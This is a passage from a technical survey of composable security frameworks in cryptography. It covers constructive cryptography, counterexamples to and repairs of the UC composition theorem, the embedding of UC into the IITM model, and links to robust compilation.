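In the computational case, however, the rule about attaching converters holds only if a feasible distinguisher remains feasible after it absorbs a feasible converter. A fixed limit on steps doesn't meet this condition. If feasible meant at most 2⁸⁰ steps, a distinguisher that used all of them could not also run a one-step converter. Maurer acknowledges that the class has to be defined asymptotically, because a distinguisher can absorb converters repeatedly, and he sees this as a reason in retrospect why cryptographers use polynomial time. The composition proof uses only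 this one property of running time, so the axioms don't settle whether padding, import or flow is the right way to measure it.

They also allow choices that earlier frameworks ruled out. Maurer and Renner distinguish *efficient* computation, which honest parties can do, from *feasible* computation, which attackers might manage. A designer could require honest parties' programs to run in polynomial time and still protect them against attackers with some form of subexponential time.

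Jost and Maurer, in *Overcoming Impossibility Results in Composable Security using Interval-Wise Guarantees*, use a later version of the theory that avoids asymptotics for computational security too. The error is now a function ε that gives a bound ε(D) for each distinguisher D, instead of a single number. Usually ε(D) is the success probability of an explicit program, built from D, against the underlying hard problem. When a designer adds a protocol π, the new error for D is the old error for the program that combines D and π. In the example above, the generator's error for D becomes its error for D combined with the tag and one-time-pad programs. The designer can calculate how much larger the combined program is without defining which computations are feasible.

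### Which systems satisfy the axioms?

In the 2012 version of *GNUC*, Hofheinz and Shoup remarked that abstract cryptography concentrates on the concepts behind cryptography and that nobody had yet fully specified it at the level of concrete machines. This was a fair description, since Maurer and Renner themselves called their theory of discrete systems work in progress and acknowledged that readers might find the framework's usefulness hard to judge without more examples.

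Maurer's 2012 paper takes the opposite view from GNUC of what a theory needs, though it does not mention GNUC. He says a security definition can do without "Asymptotics, Turing machines, and other artifacts" at this level, and insists that leaving them out loses no precision. Similarly, a theorem about groups is exact without specifying a particular group.

The two positions are compatible. The composition theorem is exact, but it holds only for systems that satisfy the axioms. Anyone who applies it to a real protocol has to describe the systems involved and check that they satisfy the axioms, which takes the kind of work that went into UC and GNUC.

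The rule about the order of connections needs a proof. *Toward an Algebraic Theory of Systems* (Matt, Maurer and colleagues, 2016) examines it for systems that compute outputs from inputs. Connecting an output to an input means finding a value that is consistent at both ends. No value is consistent when a system that flips a bit has its output connected to its own input. If the system returns the bit unchanged, both values are consistent, and the theory needs a rule for picking one. The paper shows that in some collections of systems the result depends on the order of the connections.

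They also prove that the order does not matter in two useful cases. In *Kahn networks*, a model of parallel programs, further input can only add to a system's output. In *causal systems*, an input can affect only later outputs, which makes it possible to model clocks and delays. Both results are for deterministic systems, whereas cryptography depends on random choices. Matt and colleagues suggest treating randomness as an additional input, but leave a systematic theory to future work.

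For the discrete level, Maurer himself uses the *random system*, which describes a system by its behaviour, not its program. In *Formalizing Constructive Cryptography using CryptHOL*, Lochbihler, Sefidgar and colleagues (2019) added a model of random systems to CryptHOL, a tool for computer-checked cryptographic proofs, and formalized an instance of the theory in it. This largely answers the worry about precision, but it does not supply the machine model that Hofheinz and Shoup found lacking, since a random system has no program whose steps one could count.

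### Sets of resources

A single ideal resource often specifies more than the designer intends. For example, SEC gives E the length of each message, even when the designer only meant that she learns no more than that. Maurer and Renner already worked with sets of systems instead of single systems in 2011, but they used a complicated method to match the choices available to each party. Jost and Maurer use a simpler version.

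A *specification* is now a set of resources, namely all those that have the desired properties. An authenticated channel, for instance, is the set of all channels on which nobody can forge messages, whether or not they keep the messages secret. A protocol π constructs the specification 𝒮 from ℛ if

πℛ ⊆ 𝒮,

that is, if applying π to any resource in ℛ produces one in 𝒮. Composition follows immediately. If πℛ ⊆ 𝒮 and π′𝒮 ⊆ 𝒯, then π′πℛ ⊆ π′𝒮 ⊆ 𝒯. To allow for errors, one enlarges 𝒮 by every resource whose distance from a member of 𝒮 is within the bound.

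Simulators no longer appear in the definition. They remain a convenient way to describe a set, because if σ gets information only from SEC, then σᴱSEC clearly leaks nothing but the length, whatever σ does. Designers can also describe sets in other ways, which lets them state guarantees that they could not prove with any single simulator.

### Guarantees that end when a key leaks

Suppose Alice encrypts a 1,000-bit message under a 128-bit key, and the key later leaks. The message should stay secret until the leak. A simulation proof cannot establish this, because the simulator must produce a ciphertext from the message's length alone and then, after the leak, a key that decrypts it to the actual message. Each of the 2¹²⁸ keys decrypts the ciphertext to at most one message. If the environment picks the message at random, a suitable key exists with probability at most 2¹²⁸/2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁷², so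 even a simulator with unlimited computing power almost always fails.

Cryptographers call this the *simulator commitment problem*. It arises whenever an attacker can corrupt parties while the protocol is running, and in password-based and identity-based encryption. Designers have avoided it by allowing only static corruption, using less efficient encryption schemes, or returning to definitions that don't guarantee composition. Others have given the simulator more computing time, which cannot help in the example above.

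Jost and Maurer point out that the same simulator need not work both before and after the leak. They define *interval-wise guarantees*, which compare the real and the ideal system only between two events. To compare two systems up to an event, they modify both to stop answering when it happens, and to compare them from an event onwards, they modify both to answer nothing before it.

The main example encrypts messages and adds a tag, with a separate key for each. The ideal resource is a channel that loses its protections as the keys leak. Until either key leaks, messages are confidential and nobody can forge them. If only the encryption key has leaked, messages are still authentic. Once the tag key has leaked, the channel guarantees only that messages arrive correctly if nobody interferes.

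For the encryption step, Jost and Maurer use one simulator until the first leak, and it encrypts arbitrary text of the right length. After a leak, the ideal channel reveals the full messages, so another simulator can choose a key and encrypt them honestly. The real system belongs to the intersection of the corresponding sets, and an ordinary encryption scheme is enough.

These guarantees compose. If one step holds from event P₁ until event P₂, and the next from P₁′ until P₂′, their combination holds once both P₁ and P₁′ have happened, until either P₂ or P₂′ happens. The errors add as before, after an adjustment for the programs the distinguisher absorbs. The definition needs care because allowing for errors and then cutting off the comparison gives a different set from doing the two in the opposite order.

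The method also achieves a useful form of commitment without any setup. Jost and Maurer describe the correctness, hiding and binding of a commitment as three specifications, where hiding holds only until Alice opens the commitment. A variant of ElGamal encryption satisfies all three. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because none of the specifications requires a simulator that can both read a dishonest Alice's value and fake an honest Alice's.

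Blum's protocol for tossing a coin by telephone then works. Alice commits to a random bit, Bob replies with a random bit of his own, Alice opens her commitment, and both take the XOR. The bit they get is unbiased, but Alice can hang up if she doesn't like it, and the coin toss is too weak to serve as a common reference string.

Jost and Maurer acknowledge that their approach gives up a guarantee. If an eavesdropper shows a recorded ciphertext to a friend before Alice publishes the message and the key, the friend can later verify that the recording was genuine. A simulator that works across the leak would rule this out.

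A proof that treats n possible courses of events separately, each with error ε, bounds the total error only by nε. With a thousand courses and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, this bound is below 2⁻³⁰, but it is useless if n grows too fast with the security parameter. Jost and Maurer place their notion between static and adaptive security, and leave open how often practical applications need a stronger one.

### Quantum protocols

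The axioms do not require systems to exchange bits. Maurer remarks that his composition proof would hold for analog signals, and it also holds for quantum states. A resource can therefore be a quantum channel, and a dishonest party can replace its converter with any *CPTP map*, the most general operation that quantum mechanics allows on a state.

Much recent work in the framework uses this freedom. One group of papers concerns clients who send computations to a more powerful quantum computer. A protocol is *blind* if the server learns nothing about the computation beyond what the specification allows, and *verifiable* if the client can detect wrong results. *Selectively Blind Quantum Computation* (2025) and *Composable Verification in the Circuit-Model via Magic-Blindness* (2026) define such protocols as constructions of ideal resources. *Verifiable blind observable estimation* (2025) does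 the same for measuring physical quantities, and *Verifiable blind probabilistic error cancellation* (2026) for a technique that compensates for hardware noise. *Unifying communication paradigms in measurement-based delegated quantum computing* (2025) uses the framework to treat several such protocols as modules.

The framework also lets authors choose their own measure of distance, which matters in quantum key distribution. *Defining Security in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) derives a security measure from its own axioms and shows that these axioms imply the properties that abstract cryptography requires of a distance. The resulting definition fits the framework without a separate proof about machines.

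Other applications include *Composable privacy of networked quantum sensing* (2025), on sensors that share quantum states, and *Composable Device-Independent Quantum Digital Signatures* (2026), on signatures whose security does not depend on trusting the quantum devices. Outside quantum cryptography, *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) proves its protocol secure as a construction and lists earlier analyses of functional encryption, the messaging standard DIDComm, and *ratcheting* (continually renewing keys in secure messaging).

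## Counterexamples to the UC composition theorem and their repairs

The composition proof in constructive cryptography takes a few lines because the axioms leave out machine names, message delivery and running time. UC specifies all three, and its composition theorem was false as stated in at least the 2005 and 2020 versions. In each case, cryptographers found protocols that meet every condition of the theorem but not its conclusion. They also proposed repairs, most of which tighten the rules for names and messages.

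### The versions of UC

Canetti posted the first version in December 2000 and presented it at a conference in 2001. These early texts had no separate model of computation. They described the real protocol and the ideal process with two different models. They also treated each kind of network or corruption as an extension of the basic model, so the composition theorem needed a new proof for each one.

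Three versions followed in 2005, and Canetti lists what changed in each. The version of 6 January introduced systems of machines that can create one another during a run. It also made the ideal process a special kind of protocol. Authenticated, secure and synchronous networks became ideal functionalities that a protocol can call, so one theorem covered them all. Canetti replaced the limit on running time on 28 January, after Hofheinz pointed out shortcomings in it. Küsters then found an error in the proof that a simulator for the dummy adversary is enough. Canetti changed the definition in December, but running-time problems made the new theorem false as well.

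The 2013 version moved corruption out of the basic model and into the protocols' own instructions. It also added a requirement that the attacker know the IDs and programs of all of a protocol's subroutines. Another change corrected the ideal functionality for synchronous communication, in which parties proceed in rounds. The functionality was supposed to guarantee that messages arrive, but the 2005 text did not ensure it.

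The 2018 version introduced import, which Canetti says was influenced by Küsters's model. It also added directory machines, new options for sending messages and new conditions on the calling protocol. Canetti modified the synchronous functionality again so that rounds always advance, and he thanks an anonymous referee for pointing out "scores of bugs - small and large". The 2020 journal version kept the main conditions of the 2018 composition theorem.

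### One name for two programs

Hofheinz and Shoup's 2011 counterexample to the December 2005 version needs no cryptography. It uses two small programs, here called pass and flip, and a third, pick, which calls one of them.

- *pass* waits for a starting message from its caller and forwards it to the attacker. It then waits for a bit b from the attacker and outputs b to its caller.
- *flip* does the same but outputs 1 − b.
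- *pick* receives a bit c from the environment. It starts pass if c = 0 and flip if c = 1, and gives the subroutine the same machine ID in both cases. It returns the subroutine's bit to the environment.

If messages arrive in any other order, the programs report an error to their callers.

Flip emulates pass, because a simulator only has to invert the attacker's bit. If the attacker sends 0 to flip, the environment sees 1, and the simulator gets the same result by sending 1 to pass. Hofheinz and Shoup think any reasonable framework should accept this. By the composition theorem, pick[pass→flip] should then emulate pick. In the composed protocol, the subroutine runs flip regardless of the value of c.

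The following environment tells the two apart:

1. It sends the attacker a meaningless message, because UC 2005 requires it to activate the attacker first.
2. It chooses c at random and gives it to pick.
3. The subroutine's starting message reaches the dummy adversary, who reports the subroutine's ID to the environment.
4. The environment has the dummy adversary send the bit 0 to the subroutine.
5. It outputs 1 if pick returns 1. If pick returns 0 or anything unexpected happens, it outputs 0.

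In the composed system, flip always turns the 0 into a 1, so the environment outputs 1 with probability 1. In the original system, the simulator has to choose which bit to send, and pick returns the following:

| | c = 0, subroutine runs pass | c = 1, subroutine runs flip |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator sends 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Simulator sends 1 | 1 | 0 |

Either choice gives the required 1 for only one value of c. The simulator receives the same message from the same machine ID in both cases, so it learns nothing about c. The environment therefore outputs 1 with probability at most 1/2, and its advantage is at least 1/2. This holds even if the simulator has unlimited computing power.

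The simulator could try to create the subroutine before pick does, which UC 2005 allowed, and so choose the program the subroutine runs. Suppose it creates a machine that runs pass. If c = 1, pick tries to start flip under an ID already taken by another program and gets an error, which it forwards to the environment. The environment then outputs 0, so the probability that it outputs 1 is still at most 1/2.

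The example breaks the composition proof at the step Hofheinz and Shoup call its crux. The simulator in the proof must invert bits meant for a copy of pass but leave unchanged those meant for a copy of flip that pick itself started. In UC 2005, the simulator has no way to tell these copies apart.

### How the later conditions block it

Since 2018, a protocol machine that writes to the attacker has had to reveal its code, which defeats the example as it stands. The simulator inverts the bit only if the subroutine runs pass, and reports the program to the environment as flip in both cases. Pick then returns 1 for both values of c. The problem cannot arise in GNUC, because the subroutine's ID ends with the name of its program.

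Hofheinz and Shoup warned that revealing the sender's code would not be a complete repair. Suppose pass and flip both communicate with the attacker only through a subroutine called line, which runs the same program in either case. The simulator then sees only the identity of line, which does not depend on c, so the counterexample works again.

The requirement that protocols be *subroutine exposing* covers this case, because the simulator can query the directory machines to learn whether line belongs to a session of pass. In Canetti's 2018 proof, the simulator sends each network message to or from a top-level machine of a replaced session to the copy of S_π that handles that session. For any other machine, it queries the directories of the replaced sessions in turn. If one lists the machine, the corresponding copy of S_π takes the message. Otherwise the simulator passes the message on unchanged.

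Sorting by session increases the simulator's time bound. The simulator can't determine how much import each session has received, so it gives every copy of S_π enough for the largest possible amount. With up to t sessions, its time bound is 2t times that of S_π, or 100 times for 50 sessions. Canetti notes that the bound can be much smaller when, for example, all sessions receive roughly equal import.

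The 2018 version also requires *compliant* callers. Among other things, a caller may not use the same session ID to call both the real protocol and the ideal one. Suppose a variant of pick starts both pass and flip under the session ID monday. Before flip replaces pass, these are two machines, but afterwards both calls go to the same copy of flip. That copy treats the second starting message as an error, so the composed system behaves differently for a reason unrelated to any attack.

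This rule does not clearly exclude the original pick, which makes only one call per run. The visible code blocks the 2011 example, and compliance prevents a related collision.

### Attackers that show their code

Rausch and colleagues found further errors in the 2020 journal version while translating UC protocols into the IITM model. One concerns the option for a sender to reveal its code to the recipient, with the framework guaranteeing that the code is genuine. The 2013 version always removed the attacker's identity from his network messages, but the journal version lets him reveal his identity.

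A protocol can then treat attackers differently according to their programs. In the first counterexample, the real protocol π answers its first input with the word "real" and ignores everything else. The ideal protocol φ forwards its first input to the attacker and answers "real" only if the reply comes with the code of one particular simulator, S₀. S₀ returns the first message it receives from a protocol machine, reveals its code, and ignores all later messages from the protocol. With S₀, no environment can tell φ from π, so π emulates φ.

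Now let a caller ρ pass its first input to φ and return the answer. It sends every later input to the attacker over the network. An environment that provides two inputs can tell ρ[φ→π] from ρ, whatever the simulator:

- In the composed system, the first input produces "real", and the second reaches the environment through the dummy adversary.
- With S₀ in the ideal system, the first input produces "real", but S₀ drops the second.
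- With any other simulator, φ does not recognize the code, so the first input produces no answer.

The theorem is therefore false. As the example shows, its proof fails because the larger simulator it builds around S_π has different code.

Testing a protocol against the dummy adversary is also not enough when attackers can reveal their code. Rausch and colleagues describe a real protocol that ignores the dummy adversary but sends the environment the word "real" when any other attacker reveals its code. The ideal protocol does nothing. The environment therefore cannot distinguish the two protocols when the attacker is the dummy adversary, but the real protocol is insecure against every other attacker that reveals its code.

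Letting the attacker reveal its code to the environment has the most drastic effect, because a simulator can then imitate the attacker only by running the same program. Even the one-time pad would fail, since its simulator tosses coins to make up a ciphertext while the real attacker reads one from the channel. Rausch and colleagues conclude that practically no protocol could emulate a different one, except where the simulator has nothing to do.

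They consider the rule an oversight and propose forbidding attackers from revealing their identity, as in 2013. Alternatively, the framework could let attackers claim any code they like, as the environment already can. The claim would then give a protocol no reliable information.

### A restriction that depends on who is watching

Another error concerns the identities that the environment may claim when it calls a protocol. Some protocols are secure only if the environment doesn't impersonate certain callers, as with the global clock that advances once every honest party has reported. UC therefore allows a proof to assume a rule, written ξ, restricting those identities. The caller in the composition theorem must obey the same rule.

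The journal version lets ξ depend on the state of the whole system. In the security test, that system contains only the environment, the attacker and one session of the protocol, but the composed system in which the protocol later runs also contains the caller's machines and perhaps many other sessions.

Rausch and colleagues exploit this difference with a simple example. The real protocol π answers its first input with "real", and the ideal protocol φ answers with "ideal". The caller ρ relays messages between the environment and its subroutine. The rule ξ forbids all identities unless some machine in the system runs ρ.

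In the emulation test, no machine runs ρ, so the environment may not send any input. The attacker cannot create protocol machines, so neither π nor φ ever runs, and π trivially emulates φ. Once ρ is present, the rule permits its calls to π or φ. The environment sends one input, sees "real" in the composed system and "ideal" in the original, and so distinguishes them with advantage 1.

The proposed repair lets ξ depend only on the inputs that one session has received and the outputs it has returned, excluding the code names of π and φ. This sequence of messages is the same whether ρ exists or an environment is running a copy of it. A caller that obeys ξ with φ also obeys it with π, except with negligible probability, because otherwise an environment could tell π from φ by checking ξ.

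Rausch and colleagues also considered letting ξ depend on the session's internal state. The internal states of π and φ usually differ, so a caller would need to know which of the two it is using, but composition is meant to prevent callers from telling them apart. Rausch and colleagues conclude that this more permissive rule would add no useful callers.

### Messages to whoever fits the description

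UC lets a sender address a message to the oldest machine that satisfies a condition. The 2020 theorem forbids this for inputs to subroutines but not for outputs, which allows another counterexample.

Suppose π starts an internal machine with party ID 0, and φ starts one with party ID 1. These machines discard everything they receive. The environment can't see the internal IDs, and a simulator can translate between them for the attacker, so π emulates φ. The caller ρ works in two steps:

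1. On its first input, it calls φ.
2. On its second input, it starts a helper of its own with party ID 1. It then sends the word "real" to the oldest machine with party ID 1 and forwards any reply from the helper to the environment.

In the original system, the oldest machine with party ID 1 is inside φ and discards the word. In the composed system, π contains no such machine, so the word reaches the helper, which returns it, and the environment receives "real". The order in which hidden machines were created has therefore leaked to the caller, although an environment that tests π or φ alone cannot access it.

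Rausch and colleagues propose that such a condition should never be allowed to match a machine on the other side of the boundary between a caller and its subroutine. A simpler rule would ban conditional addresses for outputs too. They think little would be lost, because the feature seems to be used mainly to let protocols write to the attacker without knowing his code.

They also found two smaller gaps. First, the journal version does not explain exactly how to interpret a condition. If the condition could be an arbitrary program, evaluating it might take exponential time, and no efficient environment could run the caller. Second, the simulator in the composition proof lacks instructions for one kind of message. They supply these instructions by copying the dummy adversary's code.

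Canetti's list of changes for 2018 includes the features involved in all three counterexamples: the option to reveal the sender's code, the flag that separates exact from conditional addresses, and the limits on claimed identities. The option to reveal the sender's code also defeats the 2011 counterexample.

### New objections since 2025

Chevalier, who worked on the translation with Rausch and Küsters, later examined UC in more detail with Sageloli. *Diving Deep Into UC* (Chevalier and Sageloli, 2025) reports counterexamples, weaknesses in the proof of the composition theorem, and limitations that make the theorem unusable for important classes of protocols. It concludes that there are "flaws in nearly all the fundamental concepts of UC". The article appeared in *IACR Communications in Cryptology* in 2026, and an extended version from May 2026 adds missing proofs, constructions and descriptions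 of problems.

These objections have different consequences for anyone who relies on UC. A counterexample refutes the theorem as written. A weak step in a proof may be harmless if someone can prove the same statement another way. A limitation leaves the theorem true but excludes protocols that people want to compose, and adding conditions can exclude even more of them. Rausch and colleagues amended individual rules. Chevalier and Sageloli revised the main definitions, making changes they call nontrivial while trying to stay close to the structure and intent of the original.

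Fixing the machines in advance, instead of allowing new ones to be created, avoids much of this trouble. Canetti included a simplified model of this kind in the 2018 version. In that model, the simulator can easily sort the attacker's messages, and the theorem replaces only one copy of a subroutine. *UC, Categorically* (Farshim, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds UC for such static systems in category theory, a mathematical theory of composition. It proves the composition theorem with a short sequence of diagrams that can be translated into equations.

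Even the standard formulation of simple UC contained some oversights, which Farshim and colleagues correct and describe as minor and technical. Their version also drops some restrictions, for instance by letting the attacker be a network of programs instead of a single machine, and they prove it equivalent to the usual one. The diagrams do not settle the disputes about full UC, however, because the counterexamples of 2011 and 2022 depend on machines that appear during a run.

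### Which flaws reached actual protocols?

The counterexamples of 2011 and 2022 rely on protocols designed only to exploit the definitions, and they do not break any protocol that people use. A published protocol would be affected only if it did something equally odd, such as checking the attacker's source code or choosing between a real subroutine and its ideal version under one name.

Hofheinz and Shoup say that none of their objections reveals a gap in an existing protocol's security proof. Rausch and colleagues expect their repairs to fit existing UC protocols without changes. They know of no protocol whose proof needs a rule ξ outside their restricted class, and the ban on revealing the attacker's code matches how cryptographers have written proofs all along. This is good evidence, but it rests on the authors' knowledge of the literature, as they did not recheck published proofs one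 by one.

The 2005 corruption rules caused a more serious problem. Hofheinz and Shoup argued that many typical security claims were false under them. This is consistent with their remark about existing proofs, because those proofs tacitly counted a party as corrupted once the attacker controlled one of its subroutines, and the 2005 rules did not. A correct theorem required changing the model or the statement, but not the protocol.

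Errors in ideal functionalities affect protocols more directly, because designers build on those specifications. The 2005 synchronous functionality did not guarantee message delivery, so any proof that relied on it for delivery rested on a false assumption. In 2018 Canetti also changed the authenticated channel so that the recipient learns the sender's full identity. A proof that a protocol realizes the older channel does not automatically show that it realizes the new one.

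Most of the remaining work is restating old results. A 2007 paper that cites the composition theorem of December 2005 relies on a statement that is false as written. To use the paper's result under the journal version, one has to specify import, add a directory machine, state which identities the environment may claim, and adopt the 2022 repairs. Parts of this are routine because UC provides standard code for the directory and for keeping sessions separate. The import and the permitted identities depend on the protocol, and someone who understands the original proof has to supply them.

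## Moving results between frameworks, and why several survive

Moving an old UC proof to another framework is harder than restating it under UC's current rules, because "π realizes φ" means something different in each framework. In UC, it means that no environment with limited import can distinguish π from φ while testing a single session. In the IITM model, environments have no import and may use all sessions at once. A proof in one framework therefore isn't automatically valid in another, even for the same protocol.

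Rausch and colleagues call it "quite disturbing" that so little is known about how the frameworks relate, because a designer might unknowingly choose one with a weaker guarantee and miss practical attacks. Their 2022 embedding of UC into the IITM model was, to their knowledge, the first work to relate two complete frameworks. Earlier comparisons had covered only single aspects, such as running time.

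### Wiring up a UC protocol

The mapping turns each program of a UC protocol into one IITM machine. Two tapes connect each pair of machines, one for calls in each direction, so if the secure channel consists of the programs chan, sign and log, it has six such tapes, and a protocol with ten programs has 90. A tape cannot connect a machine to itself, so when one copy of sign writes to another, the message goes through an extra machine that returns whatever it receives. Every message between the machines starts with the full identities of its recipient and its sender.

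Tapes alone cannot reproduce all of UC's rules for messages, so each session also gets a helper machine. Every new machine registers with the helper, which can then find the oldest machine that fits a condition. The helper also tells chan whether the intended recipient of an output exists. If not, the output goes to the environment, as it would under UC's control function.

The helper also keeps a record of import. The mapping writes import with one symbol per unit, so 872 units take 872 symbols instead of the ten bits they take in UC. It does this because the IITM model limits only how much an environment can send, and if import were written in binary, a 100-bit message could give a protocol almost 2¹⁰⁰ units.

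The mapped protocol behaves exactly like the original, even against environments with unlimited running time. The only addition is that the attacker may query the helper for the amount of import the session has received, information the environment already has.

### Security carries over

The main theorem is that if π realizes φ in UC, then the mapped π realizes the mapped φ in the IITM model. The proof uses an IITM simulator that runs the UC simulator internally and must also provide what UC's rules would have guaranteed.

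UC requires the environment to give the attacker at least as much import as the protocol, but the IITM model does not. If the environment gives the protocol 10,000 units and the outer simulator 128, the outer simulator queries the helper for the total and gives the inner simulator the missing 9,872. UC's dummy adversary also stops when its import runs out, but the IITM version never stops, so the outer simulator adds enough import that UC's dummy adversary would have kept going. All of this stays polynomial because the environment can send only a polynomial amount.

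UC may also restrict which callers the environment can impersonate. The mapping enforces this restriction with a forwarding machine that drops any input with a forbidden identity. A theorem of the IITM model then extends the result from one session to all sessions.

Results obtained with UC's composition theorem also carry over, and Rausch and colleagues derive them directly from the IITM theorem as well. UC requires that the inner machines of a session exchange inputs and outputs only with each other. The wiring of the mapped protocol enforces this, because no tape leads from an inner machine to the outside.

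Designers gain most when they combine the IITM and UC models. For example, they can use IITM to write a trading protocol in which all of Alice's channels share one signing service, and then plug in a signature scheme that someone else proved secure in UC.

The main theorem would also hold for a mapping that made every protocol look secure, so the embedding needs a result in the other direction. Rausch and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the mapped π realizes the mapped φ, and the simulator that shows this obeys UC's running-time rule, then π realizes φ in UC. So a protocol that is insecure in UC stays insecure after the mapping, provided simulators must obey that rule.

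### A puzzle the UC simulator cannot solve

The condition on the simulator is necessary if time-lock puzzles exist. Rausch and colleagues show this with two protocols, adapting an idea of Hofheinz, Unruh and Müller-Quade. The real protocol lets the environment choose the hardness of a puzzle, checks the environment's answer, and outputs "real" whether or not it is correct. The ideal protocol does the same unless the environment solves its puzzle. The simulator must then solve a puzzle of the same hardness, and if it fails, the output is "ideal".

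Suppose the security parameter is 128, a puzzle of hardness s takes s steps to solve, and the environment holds 16,384 units of import. It gives 128 units to the protocol and 128 to the simulator, as UC allows, and keeps 16,128. If both the environment and the simulator can run for n² steps on n units of import, the simulator gets 16,384 steps and the environment about 260 million. The environment picks a hardness of one million and solves the puzzle, but the simulator runs out of steps. A simulator that could run for n³ steps would have 2,097,152, but the environment would then pick a hardness of ten million. No UC simulator works, because its polynomial is fixed before the environment chooses the puzzle.

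In the IITM model, the simulator solves every puzzle the environment has solved. The running time stays polynomial because an efficient environment almost never solves puzzles beyond some polynomial hardness, and the simulator has no puzzle to solve when the environment fails. The same pair of protocols is therefore secure in one framework and insecure in the other.

Rausch and colleagues conclude that UC's rule is too strict because an ideal protocol also has to be safe as a subroutine of larger protocols, where environments can have any polynomial running time. A simulator with a similar running time is therefore no stronger than the attackers the specification already has to withstand. This reasoning seems sound on its own terms, but it leaves open whether any protocol that people want to use satisfies the looser rule but not UC's.

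### Why the IITM model does not fit into UC

Both simulators and protocols are obstacles to embedding the IITM model in UC. Some natural IITM protocols break UC's running-time rule, including ones that must handle malformed network messages. UC's composition theorem also requires a directory of each session's machines that the attacker can query, and this directory would reveal any machine whose existence an IITM protocol keeps secret.

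Protocols whose sessions share a key don't fit UC either, because its composition theorem assumes separate sessions. Putting all sessions of an IITM protocol into one UC session might help, but Rausch and colleagues leave the details to future work. At best, they expect to embed only the IITM protocols that follow UC's running-time rule and can tolerate the directory.

### Compatibility without a theorem

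Hofheinz and Shoup wanted UC results to carry over to their GNUC framework "with minimal changes". They kept most of UC's vocabulary, proved GNUC versions of its main theorems, and specified common tasks such as secure communication and commitment. But they did not prove a theorem that turns UC proofs into GNUC proofs, so anyone moving a protocol to GNUC has to restate it. For a protocol in which an arriving message creates Bob's machine, this means changing how the session starts.

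Küsters, Tuengerthal and Rausch write in *The IITM model* that results from other models "conceptually" carry over directly. The embedding supports this for UC, but Rausch and colleagues had to bridge 14 differences between the models to build it. In the process, they found the errors in UC's composition theorem.

### Diagrams and compilers

Farshim and colleagues proved that their categorical version of UC is equivalent to ordinary UC for a fixed set of parties and sessions, so results in that setting can move between the two. The categorical version uses diagrams that show programs as boxes joined by wires, and each permitted change to a diagram corresponds to a valid equation. Because the composition proof uses only these changes, it also covers systems other than Turing machines, such as quantum computers or programs in a specialized language. Maurer and Renner had sought the same generality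 with their axioms. The equivalence doesn't cover systems that create machines during a run, which is where UC and the IITM model differ most.

Another bridge leads out of cryptography. A compiler translates programs from a source language into a target language, and the translated program may run next to hostile code that nobody could have written in the source language. *Robust compilation* asks whether the translation preserves security in this situation. Patrignani, Wahby and Künnemann (2019), in *Universal Composability is Secure Compilation*, matched its parts with those of UC:

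| UC | Robust compilation |
|---|---|
| Ideal functionality | Source program |
| Protocol | Compiled program |
| Attacker | Target-language code linked to the compiled program |
| Simulator | Source-language code linked to the source program |
| Environment and its output | Trace, the sequence of visible events |

Write ⟦P⟧ for the compiled version of program P. The strongest relevant form of robust compilation requires

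∀P ∀A ∃A′ ∀t : A with ⟦P⟧ can produce t ⇔ A′ with P can produce t,

where A is target code, A′ is source code and t is a trace with its probability. The order of the quantifiers is the same as in UC, with the trace in place of the environment. The "compiler" may be a translation of a single program, from an ideal functionality to the protocol that realizes it.

In *Universal Composability Is Robust Compilation*, Patrignani, Künnemann and colleagues proved the equivalence for perfect security and checked the proof with the theorem prover Isabelle. They describe UC with a few axioms to avoid the details of each framework, and report that several UC-like frameworks satisfy them. They then used DeepSec, an automatic tool for comparing protocols, to verify a commitment protocol, including when the attacker corrupts parties during the run.

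Perfect security excludes most real protocols. In a commitment protocol by Canetti and Fischlin, Alice uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch a random n-bit string to 4n bits. She sends the output to commit to 0, or its XOR with a public random string to commit to 1. The generator can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2⁴ⁿ possible strings, so an attacker with unlimited time can try every n-bit input and learn the bit.

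Künnemann, Patrignani and Cecchetti (2024), in *Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security*, extended the equivalence between robust compilation and UC security to computational security by replacing identical behaviour with indistinguishability and considering only efficient programs. Their theorem let them use CryptoVerif, a tool for computer-checked cryptographic proofs, to establish UC security for parts of WireGuard, a protocol for virtual private networks. The result makes tools from another field available to UC, though it doesn't transfer proofs from UC to GNUC.

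### Smaller versions for everyday use

Many protocol designers never need machines that create other machines. Canetti, Cohen and Lindell (2015) worried that UC's generality might deter people used to definitions for protocols that run alone. In *A simpler variant of universally composable security for standard multiparty computation*, they introduced a restricted framework called Simplified UC, or SUC. It is designed for tasks in which a known group of parties computes something together from private inputs.

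In SUC the set of parties is fixed and no machine can join during the run, which makes the definitions of running time and composition much simpler. Authenticated channels are built in, and all communication passes through the attacker, who decides when messages arrive. SUC cannot express some tasks, such as digital signatures, which need UC's full generality because signing is a local computation and nobody knows in advance how many signatures a party will make. But any protocol written in SUC is secure there if and only if it is secure in UC, so designers who use SUC can still use UC's results.

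*Simplified Universal Composability Framework* updates a model from Wikström's 2005 thesis that imposes similar restrictions. All parties and subprotocols exist from the start, and the attacker must choose whom to corrupt before the run, though Wikström says adaptive corruption is easy to add. Session IDs are unnecessary because each run of a subprotocol has its own machines, and the wiring shows which belong together. The network is a separate machine between the parties and the attacker, and authenticated channels become a trivial ideal functionality.

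Neither version can directly express a trading server that opens new channels for whoever contacts it. The designer would have to fix the parties and channels beforehand.

Wikström gives reversible transformations that turn a protocol with many ideal functionalities into one with at most one, so anyone comparing his framework with another only has to consider the simple case. He chose this method because there are so many frameworks that it is "nearly impossible" to understand each one well enough for a valid comparison. He doesn't prove a direct equivalence with UC.

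### Why no framework won

According to Rausch and colleagues, cryptographers choose a framework for what it can express, for its notation, or because they already know it. Expressiveness clearly matters in some areas. The 2025 and 2026 papers on delegated quantum computing use abstract cryptography, whose systems can exchange quantum states without any change to the theory. The analyses of unmodified key exchange protocols used iUC because it doesn't require the parties to share a session ID.

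Different needs only partly explain why there are several frameworks. Every UC protocol fits into the IITM model, but not every IITM protocol fits into UC, yet Rausch and colleagues describe UC as the most widely used model. Some frameworks exist simply because several people solved the same problem. Wikström says that his framework and SUC were developed independently, as UC and RSIM were in 2000, and that both had the same motivation and introduced the same restrictions. The main difference, in his view, is that he built his model from the bottom up.

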